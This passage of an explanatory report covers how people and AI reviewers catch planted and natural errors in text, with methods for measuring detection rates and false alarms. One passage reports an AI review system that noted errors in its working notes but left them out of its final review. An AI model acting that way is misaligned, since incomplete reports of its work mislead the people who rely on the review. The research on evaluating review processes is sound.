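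These figures probably overstate how much people check. People like to appear careful, and the survey had just asked them how often AI makes mistakes and which kinds. Some respondents also used the word "always" loosely. One wrote "I always check if I'm not sure", then explained that a familiar subject might not need checking.

The reasons people gave are more useful than the totals. About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or absurd, or contradicts what they know. Nobody gave them a list of reasons, so others may do the same without having mentioned it. Kelley and colleagues warn that this habit could lead people to skip checking when an output contains only errors that are hard to spot. A reader who relies on suspicion would notice if a text put Nixon on the ark, but not if it put Moses there instead of Noah. The same reader would have missed the wrong deadline in the Bowles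 case, because it looked ordinary.

Other respondents said they check when a task is important, for example because it is for work or a mistake would embarrass them. This is a sensible way to choose which texts to check, but the survey didn't cover how they choose which claims to check within a text.

### What people do when they check

*Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues, 2026) recorded 22 people as they checked an article about the film industry. The researchers wrote the article and supplied the data behind it, which covered 1,724 films. A panel beside the article could list claims worth checking, check a claim automatically, answer questions, or help the reader inspect the data and draw charts. Participants chose which claims to check.

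Fifteen of the 22 participants began with the AI's list of claims. One explained, "I was lazy, I was reluctant to pick the claims one by one". Most of the fifteen then looked for more claims on their own. Two participants checked only claims from the list. The seven who didn't start with the list began by scanning the text for numbers, superlatives and comparisons.

Neither approach starts by identifying the claims that the article's conclusion depends on. In the bridge briefing, a reader scanning for numbers would pick out the peripheral 18% figure as readily as the cost of a repair. But the instructions asked participants to look for claims based on data, so looking for numbers was natural. People reading for another purpose might choose differently.

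The article contained six claims whose status the researchers had fixed in advance. Three were true, two were misleading, and one was impossible to verify from the data. The researchers compared 79 of the participants' verdicts on these claims with their own:

| Researchers' verdict | Claims | Participants' verdicts | Verdicts that agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 45 | 42 (93%) |
| Misleading | 2 | 29 | 15 (52%) |
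| Impossible to verify | 1 | 5 | 3 (60%) |

Participants accepted nearly all of the true claims but recognised only about half of the misleading ones. Most of the mistakes concerned a claim that audiences universally prefer serious stories, which was based on an accurate figure, the high average rating of dramas. A participant who charted the ratings would have found the figure correct and might not have checked whether it supported the conclusion.

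This shows that readers' attention does not always favour the main point. The figure was a supporting detail and the preference was the conclusion, yet many people missed the error in the conclusion. Figures are easier to check than inferences, and people may have confirmed the figure and thought they had checked the whole claim.

The table contains about 15 verdicts for each true or misleading claim but only five for the unverifiable one, so people may also have skipped that claim more often. With only one unverifiable claim, we cannot tell whether they skipped it because it was hard to check or for some other reason.

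Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured detection more directly, with 162 people recruited online. Each person judged 15 answers that an AI model had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The answers covered details such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% were wrong because the researchers had asked the model for plausible mistakes, which they then edited to match the style of the correct answers.

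One group could consult the full article, a second saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw an AI-written explanation of the answer. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

| Help available | Seconds per correct judgement | Judgements that were correct | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% |
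| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 41% |

Overall accuracy hides the difference that matters most to a reviewer. Because 70% of the answers were right, somebody who accepted everything would score 70% for accuracy while catching no errors. The detection rate follows from the other figures:

**detection rate = ½ × [1 + (accuracy − acceptance) ÷ share of answers that were wrong]**

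Accepting a correct answer raises accuracy and acceptance equally, so the difference between the two depends only on what people did with the wrong answers. For the group with AI explanations, this gives ½ × [1 + (0.808 − 0.865) ÷ 0.3], or about 41%. The results are approximate because the calculation assumes that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong for everyone. Irons and colleagues confirm that the group with AI explanations did significantly worse on wrong answers than either of the other groups.

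Irons and colleagues tested AI explanations under difficult conditions. They prompted a fairly small model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. They also told participants that a different AI would judge whether the answer was correct and explain its judgment. A stronger model with neutral instructions might have helped people more. But all three groups may look more careful than typical users, because the researchers excluded responses from people who hardly opened the supporting material.

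Both studies give good reason to distrust people's reports of their own checking. In the Irons experiment, average confidence was 4.1 out of 5 with the full article and 4.2 with the AI explanation, although the group with the explanation caught far fewer errors. The participants who checked the film article rated their confidence at an average of 6.35 out of 7, but recognised only about half of the misleading claims.

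### Comparing central and peripheral claims in AI text

None of these studies directly compares how often people catch errors in the central and peripheral claims of AI text. The survey didn't measure detection, and the film article wasn't written by AI. Irons and colleagues come closest, because they compared simple answers, such as a study's location, with longer ones, such as its main finding or recommendations. People were less accurate on the longer ones.

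This comparison does not separate how important an answer is from how hard it is to check. The result appears to contradict the detection hypothesis because a study's location is usually less central than its main finding. But the longer answers contained lists and summaries, which had more parts to check and required readers to consult more of the article.

The layout also left participants little chance to overlook anything. Each answer had its own row, with a tick and a cross beside it, and participants had to judge all five answers before moving to the next article. A reader of a finished report, by contrast, can pass over a background sentence without judging it. An experiment that requires a verdict on every claim measures how well people judge the claims they examine, but not which claims they would examine unprompted.

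With a small change, Baker and Wagner's method would work for AI text. An investigator could put the same false fact in two texts with different conclusions, instead of moving it between clauses. For example, a wrong opening year for the Mill Lane bridge is peripheral in a briefing about repair costs but central in an application to protect the bridge as a historic structure. The sentence containing the year could be identical in both texts, so its grammar and the difficulty of checking it would be the same. Participants would read the whole text and mark whatever they thought was wrong, without being given a list of claims.

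Researchers have long planted errors in scientific manuscripts to test peer reviewers, so the basic technique is familiar. The investigator would need many such pairs, because one date might be unusually easy or hard to spot. Some participants should get no warning about errors, because in the Reagan experiment the warning changed detection by 27 percentage points, more than twice the gap between main and subordinate clauses.

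## How to measure a review process with planted errors

An evaluator who plants errors in a text knows how many there are and where, so they can easily calculate what share reviewers catch. Medical journals' trials of their own peer reviewers are useful models for testing the review of AI text, although the researchers sorted errors by seriousness, not by whether the affected claim was central.

### What the peer review trials found

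For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt and colleagues sent a journal's reviewers a fictitious manuscript with 10 major and 13 minor errors. They received 203 reviews.

| Reviewer's recommendation | Major errors found | Minor errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | 39.1% | 25.2% |
| Accept | 17.3% | 11.8% |

Even the reviewers who wanted to reject the paper found only about four of the ten major errors. Both groups were about one and a half times as likely to catch a major error as a minor one. Finding errors is itself a reason to recommend rejection, so the gap between the groups is harder to interpret.

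A larger trial at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, gave similar results. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) took three published reports of randomised trials, disguised their origin, and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. They sent the three papers to the same reviewers several months apart. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors, or 29% to 33%. *Keep calm and carry on* (Houghton, 2022) reports that they found an average of 0.85 to 1.09 of the five minor errors, or 17% to 22%. Between 418 and 522 reviewers read each paper.

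Detection also depended on the type of error. Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. For each paper, more than 60% of the reviewers who rejected it mentioned this flaw, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are especially likely to miss major errors concerning a study's context. Such errors are not always peripheral, because context can include the reason for doing the study.

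"Minor" in these trials means less serious, which is not the same as peripheral. The Mill Lane briefing could contain all four combinations:

| | In a central claim | In a peripheral claim |
|---|---|---|
| Small error | A new bridge costs £3.5 million instead of £3.4 million | The bridge opened in 1932 instead of 1931 |
| Serious error | The lifetimes of the repair and the new bridge are the wrong way round | The deadline for objections is 24 March instead of 14 March |

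The trials therefore show that reviewers catch serious errors more often than small ones, but don't test the detection hypothesis. Many of the planted errors were also flaws in a study's design, which reviewers find by reasoning about methods, whereas they find a wrong date by looking it up.

### Why the control group matters

The *BMJ* trial mainly tested whether training helps. After reviewing the first paper, one group attended a one-day workshop, another received a self-teaching package, and a control group got no training. On the second paper, the control group found 2.13 major errors on average, the workshop group 2.96 and the self-taught group 3.14. About six months later, on the third paper, the differences were no longer statistically significant after adjustment. A later Cochrane review of ten studies concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

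All three groups had found about 2.6 errors in the first paper, so the control group's average fell by nearly half an error without any change in its training. The reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors than those who stayed (2.11 against 2.67), which should have raised the later average. The second paper's errors were therefore probably harder to find. The self-taught reviewers gained a whole error relative to the control group, but without that comparison they would have appeared to gain only about half an error.

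Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new checklist or tool improves the review of AI text. If they plant ten errors before the change and ten different ones afterwards, any difference in how many reviewers catch could reflect the difficulty of the errors more than the effect of the change. Some reviewers should therefore keep working in the old way, on the same texts as the reviewers who use the new checklist or tool.

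### Putting the same error in two settings

Comparing central with peripheral claims raises a similar difficulty, because some errors may be easier to spot than others. The best solution is to keep the error the same and change the surrounding text, so that the claim is central in one version and peripheral in the other.

Science News' *Journal bias* describes an experiment of this kind, which the surgeon Seth Leopold presented at a conference on peer review. Leopold's team wrote two versions of a report on a fictitious trial comparing two ways of giving antibiotics around surgery. One treatment worked better in the first version, and neither clearly did in the second. Both versions had the same methods section and the same five subtle errors in the same places. More than 200 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals took part, and those who read the version with no clear difference were at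 least twice as likely to catch at least one error. Because the errors were identical, the paper's result must have affected how closely reviewers looked or how willing they were to object.

Science News also reports an earlier study in which Povl Riis and colleagues gave Scandinavian reviewers the same paper, containing planted errors, in English or in their own language. Reviewers missed the errors more often when they read it in English.

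To compare central and peripheral claims, the evaluator plants the same error in texts with different conclusions. In the previous section's example, a wrong opening year was peripheral in the repair briefing but central in the heritage application. One such pair isn't enough, because people may read the heritage application more carefully. The evaluator therefore also plants an error in the lifetime of a repair, which is central to the briefing but which the heritage application could mention in passing. The detection rates below are invented.

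| Planted error | In the repair briefing | In the heritage application |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong opening year | Peripheral: 40% caught | Central: 60% caught |
| Wrong lifetime for a repair | Central: 80% caught | Peripheral: 60% caught |

Reviewers caught an average of 70% of the errors in central claims and 50% of those in peripheral claims, a difference of 20 percentage points. An evaluator who tested only the briefing would have found a difference of 40 points (80% against 40%), half of it because the wrong lifetime is easier to spot than the wrong year in either text.

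### A procedure for AI text

A test of this kind needs a few dozen topics, each with texts like the two about Mill Lane.

1. Start with AI-written texts in which somebody has checked every claim. Otherwise a reviewer who flags one of the model's own errors will seem to have raised a false alarm. Checking may take several people. Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, knew of 37 discrepancies in a published paper after long analysis, and their readers found two more.

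2. Write each error so that it fits a central claim in one text and a peripheral claim in the other, with the same wording in both. Mention the false fact only once in each text, so that reviewers can't catch it by comparing two sentences. If the same fact won't work in both texts, match like with like, such as a date with a date.

3. Measure how hard each error is to look up. Give the false claims one at a time to people who won't take part in the main test, and record how long they take and how often they reach the right verdict. Reviewers should have the same sources whichever version they read. If central errors turn out to be quicker to check than peripheral ones, replace some of them.

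4. Use a random number generator to decide who gets which version. Each reviewer should see errors in both central and peripheral claims, but only one text on each topic. Somebody who read both Mill Lane texts would see that the opening years disagreed.

5. Ask people to review as they normally do, without saying how many errors there are. Put one or two in most texts and none in others. Leopold's team told reviewers that a test manuscript might arrive at some point during the year and let them opt out, but didn't identify it when it came. This lets people consent without telling them when to be careful.

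6. Decide in advance what counts as catching an error. "Check the dates" is too vague, while "1913 looks wrong" is enough. Two people should score the reviews separately without knowing which version each reviewer had. In the *BMJ* trial, Schroter and colleagues had two researchers score each review without knowing who wrote it or what training the reviewer had received. Their agreement was 0.91, where 1 is perfect.

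7. Count how often reviewers flag true claims as well as false ones, separately for central and peripheral claims.

Cole and colleagues show why the definition needs to come first. They originally counted places where a paper's tables didn't mark a statistically significant change. Their study's peer reviewers pointed out that participants were looking for contradictions and might have noticed the missing marks without thinking they counted. Cole and colleagues agreed and dropped most of these cases from the analysis.

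A scorer should also record whether the reviewer's proposed correction is right. Replacing a wrong opening year with another wrong year counts as detection, but the text still contains an error.

### Counting false alarms

A reviewer who flags every claim catches every error, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, the share of true claims the reviewer flags. Comparing the two rates also helps explain why reviewers catch fewer peripheral errors. They may be worse at telling true peripheral claims from false ones, or less willing to object to something that seems unimportant.

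Psychologists separate these explanations with a measure called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

**d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)**

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. A reviewer who flags true and false claims equally often has a d′ of zero. The table shows two invented review teams with the same detection rates.

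| Team and kind of claim | Errors caught | True claims flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A, central | 80% | 20% | 1.68 |
| Team A, peripheral | 30% | 2% | 1.53 |
| Team B, central | 80% | 5% | 2.49 |
| Team B, peripheral | 30% | 5% | 1.12 |

Team A distinguishes true from false almost equally well in central and peripheral claims, but it is much more willing to query central ones. Asking its reviewers to report smaller doubts about peripheral claims could catch more errors but also produce more false alarms. Team B is worse at judging peripheral claims, so the same request would mostly add false alarms. Team B probably needs more time or better sources.

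The measure depends on the assumption that reviewers' doubts about true and false claims both follow normal curves with the same spread. It also needs plenty of true claims, because if a reviewer sees only 20 true peripheral claims, wrongly flagging one more raises the false alarm rate by five percentage points.

### How many errors to plant

The smaller the gap an evaluator wants to detect, the more planted errors the test needs. Baker and Wagner's detection rates for paragraphs, 80% and 69%, give a realistic gap to plan for. If p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates, the approximate number needed of each kind is:

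**n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

The 7.85 gives the usual 80% power at a 5% significance level. For 80% and 69%, the calculation is:

**7.85 × (0.160 + 0.214) ÷ 0.0121 ≈ 243**

A slightly more exact version of the formula gives about 245. The table uses that version for other possible rates.

| Central errors caught | Peripheral errors caught | Planted errors needed of each kind |
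|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | about 15 |
| 80% | 60% | about 80 |
| 80% | 69% | about 245 |
| 80% | 75% | about 1,100 |

A small test would probably detect a gap as wide as the one in the earlier 100-claim example, but detecting a gap like Baker and Wagner's would take a large test. A small test that finds no significant difference therefore doesn't show that reviewers treat the two kinds of claim equally.

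The last column gives the number of opportunities to catch an error, so one error that ten people review counts as ten. If each reviewer reads three texts with a central error and three with a peripheral one, 82 reviewers provide 246 opportunities of each kind.

Careful reviewers tend to catch more errors of every kind, so these opportunities are not independent. If one group of reviewers saw only central errors and another saw only peripheral ones, the evaluator would need more reviewers. With three errors per reviewer and a correlation of 0.1, the correction described earlier for errors that cluster within documents gives a factor of 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.2. That raises the requirement from 245 to 294 opportunities of each kind, or 98 reviewers in each group. Giving every reviewer both kinds of error avoids most of this increase, because a careless reviewer then lowers both detection rates.

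Opportunities to catch errors also cluster by error, and some errors can be much harder to notice than others. In the paper that Cole and colleagues used, 18% of readers noticed the most noticed discrepancy, while nobody noticed one of the others. If 82 people review the same three pairs of texts, the evaluator learns a lot about those pairs but little about other texts. Once each text has had several readers, adding topics is therefore usually more useful than adding reviewers.

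An organisation with five reviewers may not be able to run a test this large, but it can still estimate its own detection rate for peripheral errors. With 40 independent chances to catch a planted error and a detection rate of 30%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. That is wide, but it can rule out a claim that the team catches most peripheral errors.

### Estimating the errors nobody planted

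Planted errors show how well reviewers find errors the evaluator invented. Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two reviewers' findings to estimate how many natural errors a text contains.

Biologists developed the method to count animals. They catch and mark some fish in a lake, release them, and later catch a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch have marks, the marked fish probably make up about a quarter of the population. Researchers have applied it to faults in software since 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. The usual aim is to decide whether a document needs another inspection. In *Evaluating capture-recapture models with two inspectors* (2001), El Emam and Laitenberger studied how well the method works for this with only two inspectors.

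For two reviewers, A and B, the simplest formula is:

**estimated total errors = errors A found × errors B found ÷ errors both found**

The share of B's errors that A also found estimates A's detection rate. Dividing the number A found by that rate gives the total.

Suppose a long report has 10 errors in central claims, and each reviewer catches 80% of them. It also has 40 errors in peripheral claims, and each reviewer catches 30% of those. If the reviewers work independently, both find 64% of the central errors (0.8 × 0.8) and 9% of the peripheral ones (0.3 × 0.3). On average, the results are:

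| | Central | Peripheral | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number of errors | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Found by A | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Found by B | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Found by both | 6.4 | 3.6 | 10 |
| Estimated number of errors | 8 × 8 ÷ 6.4 = 10 | 12 × 12 ÷ 3.6 = 40 | 20 × 20 ÷ 10 = 40 |

Separate estimates for central and peripheral errors add up to the true total of 50, but the pooled estimate is 40. In the pooled list, A found 10 of B's 20 errors, so A seems to detect 50% of errors. The true rate is 40% (20 of 50).

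The pooled estimate is too low because the formula assumes independence, meaning that B is equally likely to find an error whether or not A found it. In the pooled list, the errors A found are more likely to be central than the ones A missed, and B is also good at finding central errors. The two lists therefore overlap more than they would under independence, even if the reviewers never speak to each other. Together they found 30 different errors (20 + 20 − 10), so the pooled estimate implies that 10 remain, when the true number is 20.

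Separating central from peripheral claims may not be enough. If reviewers have a 50% chance of detecting half of the 40 peripheral errors and a 10% chance of detecting the other half, each reviewer still finds 12 on average, but the other reviewer also finds 5.2 of those, and the estimated total falls to about 28. Splitting the errors further, for instance into dates, statistics and references, can help if there are enough of each.

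The estimate will also be too low if the reviewers share blind spots. This is a particular concern with two runs of the same AI model, which may miss the same errors. If the reviewers divide the work, so that A checks only numbers and B checks only references, they will find few errors in common and the estimate will be much too high.

Estimates from small overlaps are also unstable. The overlap of 3.6 peripheral errors is an average, and a real pair of reviewers might easily have two or six in common. If each reviewer finds 12 errors, an overlap of two gives an estimate of 72 and an overlap of six gives 24. A common adjustment, the Chapman estimator, adds one to each of the three counts before applying the formula, then subtracts one from the result. It gives 55 and 23 for the same overlaps, and still produces an estimate when there is no overlap. The range remains wide, so the method works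 better on a batch of texts than on a single one.

### When planted errors are easier than real ones

The detection rate for planted errors is useful only if reviewers would catch natural errors at about the same rate. People who plant errors may choose ones that are too obvious, because they want a clear right answer.

Cole and colleagues tested readers on natural errors. They asked 260 people, from medical students to professors, to look for discrepancies (results that could not both be true) in the tables and figures of a published report on a heart treatment. The report contained 39 discrepancies, so the readers had 10,140 chances to find one, and they did so 474 times (4.7%). Most readers (62%) found none. Nobody noticed that the figures implied a patient with a score of −24.8 on a heart failure scale that has no negative values.

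This is far below the roughly 30% for planted major errors in the *BMJ* trial, but the groups aren't comparable. Half of Cole's readers were medical students, and the median time spent was 20 minutes. Only 30% of the readers described looking for discrepancies in both main tables. Finding the errors also took different skills. Reviewers can question a trial's method after reading about it, but many of these discrepancies could be found only by doing arithmetic.

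The best way to make planted errors realistic is to copy real ones. For example, an evaluator could imitate the misplaced values in *Beyond fabrication* by taking a figure from the neighbouring row of the source table. Real errors can also come from an organisation's record of past corrections, but that record will over-represent errors that are easy to notice, so errors found in a slow, thorough audit are better.

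*Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* chose its errors more systematically. It planted ten in each of five papers by breaking published guidelines on what a medical study should report. Each error therefore has a clear definition and other researchers can reproduce the method, but the method covers only the kinds of error that the guidelines address.

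Capture-recapture can help check whether planted errors are realistic. If reviewers catch 60% of planted peripheral errors, but reviewer A finds only 30% of the natural peripheral errors that reviewer B found, the planted errors are probably too easy. The true catch rate for natural errors may be even lower than 30%, because errors that both reviewers find tend to be the easy ones.

### When reviewers guess or stop early

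People may behave differently if they suspect a test. Schroter and colleagues told reviewers that the papers were part of a study and didn't pay them, which might have made some more careful and others less so. Some reviewers searched for the papers and found that they came from published articles. A few of these reviewers assumed that the papers must be good, while others realised that somebody had tampered with them and looked harder for errors. Volunteers may also be unusual, since only 48% of the reviewers the *BMJ* researchers assessed agreed to take part.

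A text with 14 or 23 errors also looks suspicious. Planting one or two errors among many true claims is more realistic, and mixing test texts into ordinary work makes them harder to recognise. Afterwards, the evaluator can ask reviewers whether they suspected a test and check whether those who did found a larger share of the errors.

Planting many errors creates another problem, because a reviewer who has found enough to reject a paper may not list the rest. In a 1998 study described in *The Peer Review Process*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper, and no reviewer found more than five. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, wrote in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that she had reviewed a paper with eight planted errors for the *BMJ*. She had listed three fatal flaws, said there were others, and offered a fuller list if the editors wanted one, but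 they never asked for it.

Greenhalgh's point matters especially for peripheral errors. A reviewer who finds that a briefing has swapped the lifetimes of a repair and a new bridge may send it back without mentioning that the opening year is also wrong. The year then counts as missed even if the reviewer noticed it. Planting central and peripheral errors in different texts avoids this problem. An evaluator who wants to know what reviewers notice, and not just what they report, should instruct them to report every error, however small. That request may make reviewers more thorough than usual, so the result is closer to an upper limit on their ordinary performance.

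### Getting the errors out again

A planted error that reaches readers is as harmful as a natural one. The evaluator should plant errors only in copies and keep the original where reviewers can't edit it. The evaluator should also log the wording and position of every planted error, along with the correct fact. *Mentored peer review* also got permission from the journal and the papers' authors before altering published work, and released the full list of errors with its results.

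Reviewers need the list of planted errors too. Like Baker and Wagner's readers, they may remember a false fact they never objected to, and they might repeat it later. Any AI system that had access to the altered copies should lose that access, in case it draws on them for another text.

If the test used real drafts, the reviewers will also have made useful corrections to the altered copies. Somebody has to transfer these corrections to the original by hand, because publishing the corrected copy would also publish every planted error the reviewers missed.

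## What AI reviewers catch and miss

By default, AI reviewers don't seem to check footnotes as carefully as conclusions, though in principle they could, since they don't get bored. In the one experiment that graded planted errors by their distance from a paper's main claims, AI reviewers caught fewer of the distant ones. Most other studies vary only the type of error, and the best recent one found that AI reviewers were worst at catching misreported sources.

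### Errors far from the main claim

In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 papers from AI conferences. A language model first mapped each paper's claims, evidence, methods and experimental details, and linked related items. An item's distance was the number of links between it and the nearest main claim. For each distance, Teo and colleagues made a separate copy of the paper and changed one item at that distance so that it contradicted the rest.

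Each system wrote several reviews of a copy, and an error counted as caught if any of those reviews identified it. The best system, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, caught more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, and the best of the three older systems caught about a quarter as many. Every system caught a smaller share as the distance grew, except at distance six, where there were only 18 papers.

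This supports the detection hypothesis, but these errors differ in more than distance. A paper usually repeats its main claim in the abstract, introduction and conclusion, so a false version contradicts several other sentences. An experimental detail may appear only once or twice. Distance is also a rough measure of importance, because a conclusion can depend on a sample size several links away. No published study seems to have tested AI reviewers by placing the same error in texts with different conclusions.

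*ProReviewer* (2026) comes close to testing how an error's centrality affects whether AI reviewers catch it. It tested review systems on 115 papers, each with one planted error in a finding, a result or a conclusion. One system, AI-Scientist-v2, caught 27% of the errors in conclusions and 9% of those in findings. The ProReviewer system, which uses a much smaller model, caught between 24% and 29% of each kind, so the imbalance isn't inevitable. But findings and results are hardly peripheral, and each rate is based on about 40 papers. ProReviewer also recorded some errors in its working notes but left them out of the final review.

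### Errors that need another document

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They varied the errors' type and severity, but not their centrality. Citation errors misreported what a cited work had done or found. The table compares GPT-5.5, given detailed instructions, with Skepthical, a system that Zubeldia and colleagues built from several models. Skepthical has to open the cited papers.

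| Reviewer and field | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, astrophysics | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% |
| Skepthical, astrophysics | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% |
| GPT-5.5, machine learning | 58% | 91% | 91% | 84% |
| Skepthical, machine learning | 53% | 91% | 78% | 84% |

Both reviewers caught citation errors least often in both fields. The severity levels aren't comparable across error types, so these particular citation errors may have been harder to catch. Citation errors may also be harder to catch in general, because a misreported source can look fine until somebody opens it, whereas a reviewer can often find a wrong number by comparing two parts of the same paper.

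Opening the sources helped in astrophysics but not in machine learning. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned enough of the machine-learning literature to catch many errors without the sources. General knowledge of the field was also enough to detect 14 of the 45 machine-learning errors, compared with 4 of the 45 in astrophysics. A reviewer that relies on memory is therefore likely to be weakest on obscure facts, which are also the facts AI writers tend to get wrong.

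A reviewer with access to sources may not use them. Zubeldia and colleagues also tested Claude Code, an AI agent that could download papers during the review. In the astrophysics test it never downloaded one, and it caught 27% of the citation errors.

### Where the reviewer looks

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *When Figures Disagree with Text*, tested AI reviewers on real errors instead of planted ones. They took 31 manuscripts in which human reviewers had found a figure or table that contradicted the text, and had six AI models write 1,445 reviews without telling them about the contradiction. Of these reviews, 60.6% mentioned the flawed figure or table, but AI graders accepted only 3.3% as identifying the contradiction. The 3.3% is probably too high, because two of the researchers rechecked 19 of the accepted reviews and agreed on only 10.

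A review that discusses a figure hasn't necessarily checked it. In a matched comparison, reviews mentioned the flawed item 57.9% of the time and the nearest item without a flaw 53.6% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues also varied salience by drawing a border around the flawed item. Compared with a border around an unrelated figure, this raised the share of accepted diagnoses by 1.1 percentage points, which is within the normal variation between runs. Naming the item in the prompt, without saying that anything was wrong with it, worked much better:

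| Change to the review | Reviews accepted as identifying the contradiction |
|---|---|
| None | 4.3% |
| General instruction to look for contradictions | 7.0% |
| Flawed item named in the prompt | 20.4% |
| Model picks the most central items, then checks three | 4.8% |

The last row matters most for peripheral errors. The three items the model ranked most central included the flawed one in only 34% of runs. Importance was a poor guide to where these errors were, though checking the most important items first may still be sensible. Zhang and colleagues didn't vary how central the flawed item was, so their results don't show whether the models would have done better if it had been more central.

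Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2026) argue in *ReFACT* that models focus on prominent terms instead of the actual error. They took Reddit answers to science questions and changed a term or reversed a statement in each, for example by replacing "DNA" with "RNA". They then asked models to mark the wrong words. About 61% of the incorrect marks fell on text unrelated to the error.

That figure is weaker evidence about salience than it seems. About 35% of the incorrect marks were on general phrases, compared with 12.5% on unrelated technical terms and 8.8% on unrelated names. Wang and colleagues didn't vary the prominence of the words or measure it separately. They didn't compare the marks with random guesses, most of which would also miss a two-word error in a 130-word answer. The models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, are old.

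### What the reviewer is told

In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) tested whether asking for verification helps. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 conference submissions and varied the type of error, but not the errors' centrality or salience. The reviewers were Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, two older open-weight models.

With an ordinary prompt, the models caught 12.1% of the errors. Pixtral-Large caught about two-thirds of the invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" result with a p-value of 0.08, while Qwen caught between 17% and 28%. Pixtral-Large caught 20% to 36% of the numbers in the abstract or introduction that contradicted the results, and Qwen caught almost none. Neither model caught any of the reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy falls when the tables show it rising.

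Adding a one-sentence request for verification raised detection, but only to 22.2%. The request listed specific comparisons, such as checking the numbers in the abstract against those in the tables. Zhang and colleagues' instruction was more general, which may be why it had no clear effect.

Newer models can gain much more from detailed instructions. In the astrophysics papers that Zubeldia and colleagues used, Claude Code caught 29% of all errors when asked only to write a referee report and 61% when told in detail what to check. It wrote 21 programs to test the papers' numbers and mathematics when given the detailed instructions, and none when given the simple request.

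Information about the writer can also change how much a reviewer checks. In *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short briefs against company filings and could look up one line of a filing at a time. Each brief gave nine figures, three for each of three companies. According to the prompt, each look-up took 3 minutes and each error that escaped review would waste 10 hours. Checking all nine figures therefore took 27 minutes, which was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error (27 ÷ 600).

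When told the true error rate, the reviewer usually followed this arithmetic. At 2%, about three-quarters of its reviews involved no look-ups, and at 10% or more it checked everything. Lijo then gave it 40 drafts, 12 of which contained a wrong figure, and varied only what it was told about them:

| Stated share of drafts with an error | Average look-ups, out of 9 | Wrong figures missed, out of 12 |
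|---|---|---|
| 30% (true) | 9.0 | 0 |
| 3% (false) | 1.85 | 9 |
| 3% (false), with advice to treat such figures as unverified | 2.05 | 7 |

The false 3% cut the detection rate from 100% to 25%. The reviewer could still recognise errors, since it corrected the figure whenever a look-up exposed one, but it did fewer look-ups. The advice hardly helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3% unverified and then checked nothing.

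Lijo varied the stated error rate, not centrality or salience, and tested only one reviewer model. But the same reasoning could lead an AI reviewer to skip background claims if its instructions call them reliable or unimportant.

### Checking every claim

Low cost is the best argument for AI reviewers. In Litvak's test on psychology papers, GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents a paper, or four cents for each planted error it caught. At that price, a publisher could afford several passes over a text, including one for the background claims that people tend to skip.

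AI reviewers also do tedious checks that people often avoid. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. They praised the AI reviewers for reading the authors' code and noticing inconsistencies between sections. No human reviewer had raised about a quarter of the AI criticisms, and 82% of those were correct. The scientists rated these criticisms as highly significant slightly less often than the others, so AI reviewers may pick up some smaller problems that people leave out. Kim and colleagues planted no errors and didn't vary centrality or salience, so they couldn't measure a detection rate.

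The AI reviewers also made more mistakes than the best human reviewers. The scientists judged 82% to 86% of the AI criticisms correct, depending on the model, compared with 92% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. In 37 comments, the scientists complained that an AI reviewer had said something was missing when it was in the paper or its supplementary material. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 said that an air-quality study hadn't corrected a known bias in climate models, but the paper described the correction and gave its equation. Kim and colleagues think the models lost such details when summarising long material to save space, though they didn't test this. If they are right, criticisms of peripheral claims are especially prone to this mistake, because authors often put supporting detail in supplementary files.

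False alarms matter more when errors are rare. In the earlier 100-claim example, 4 of the 80 peripheral claims were false. A reviewer that flagged 90% of false claims and 10% of true ones would raise, on average, 3.6 correct alarms and 7.6 false ones, and someone would have to check them all. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) found a similar problem in reviews of computer-chip designs. Recent models such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged at least 96% of the faulty designs, but AI reviewers routinely rejected correct ones.

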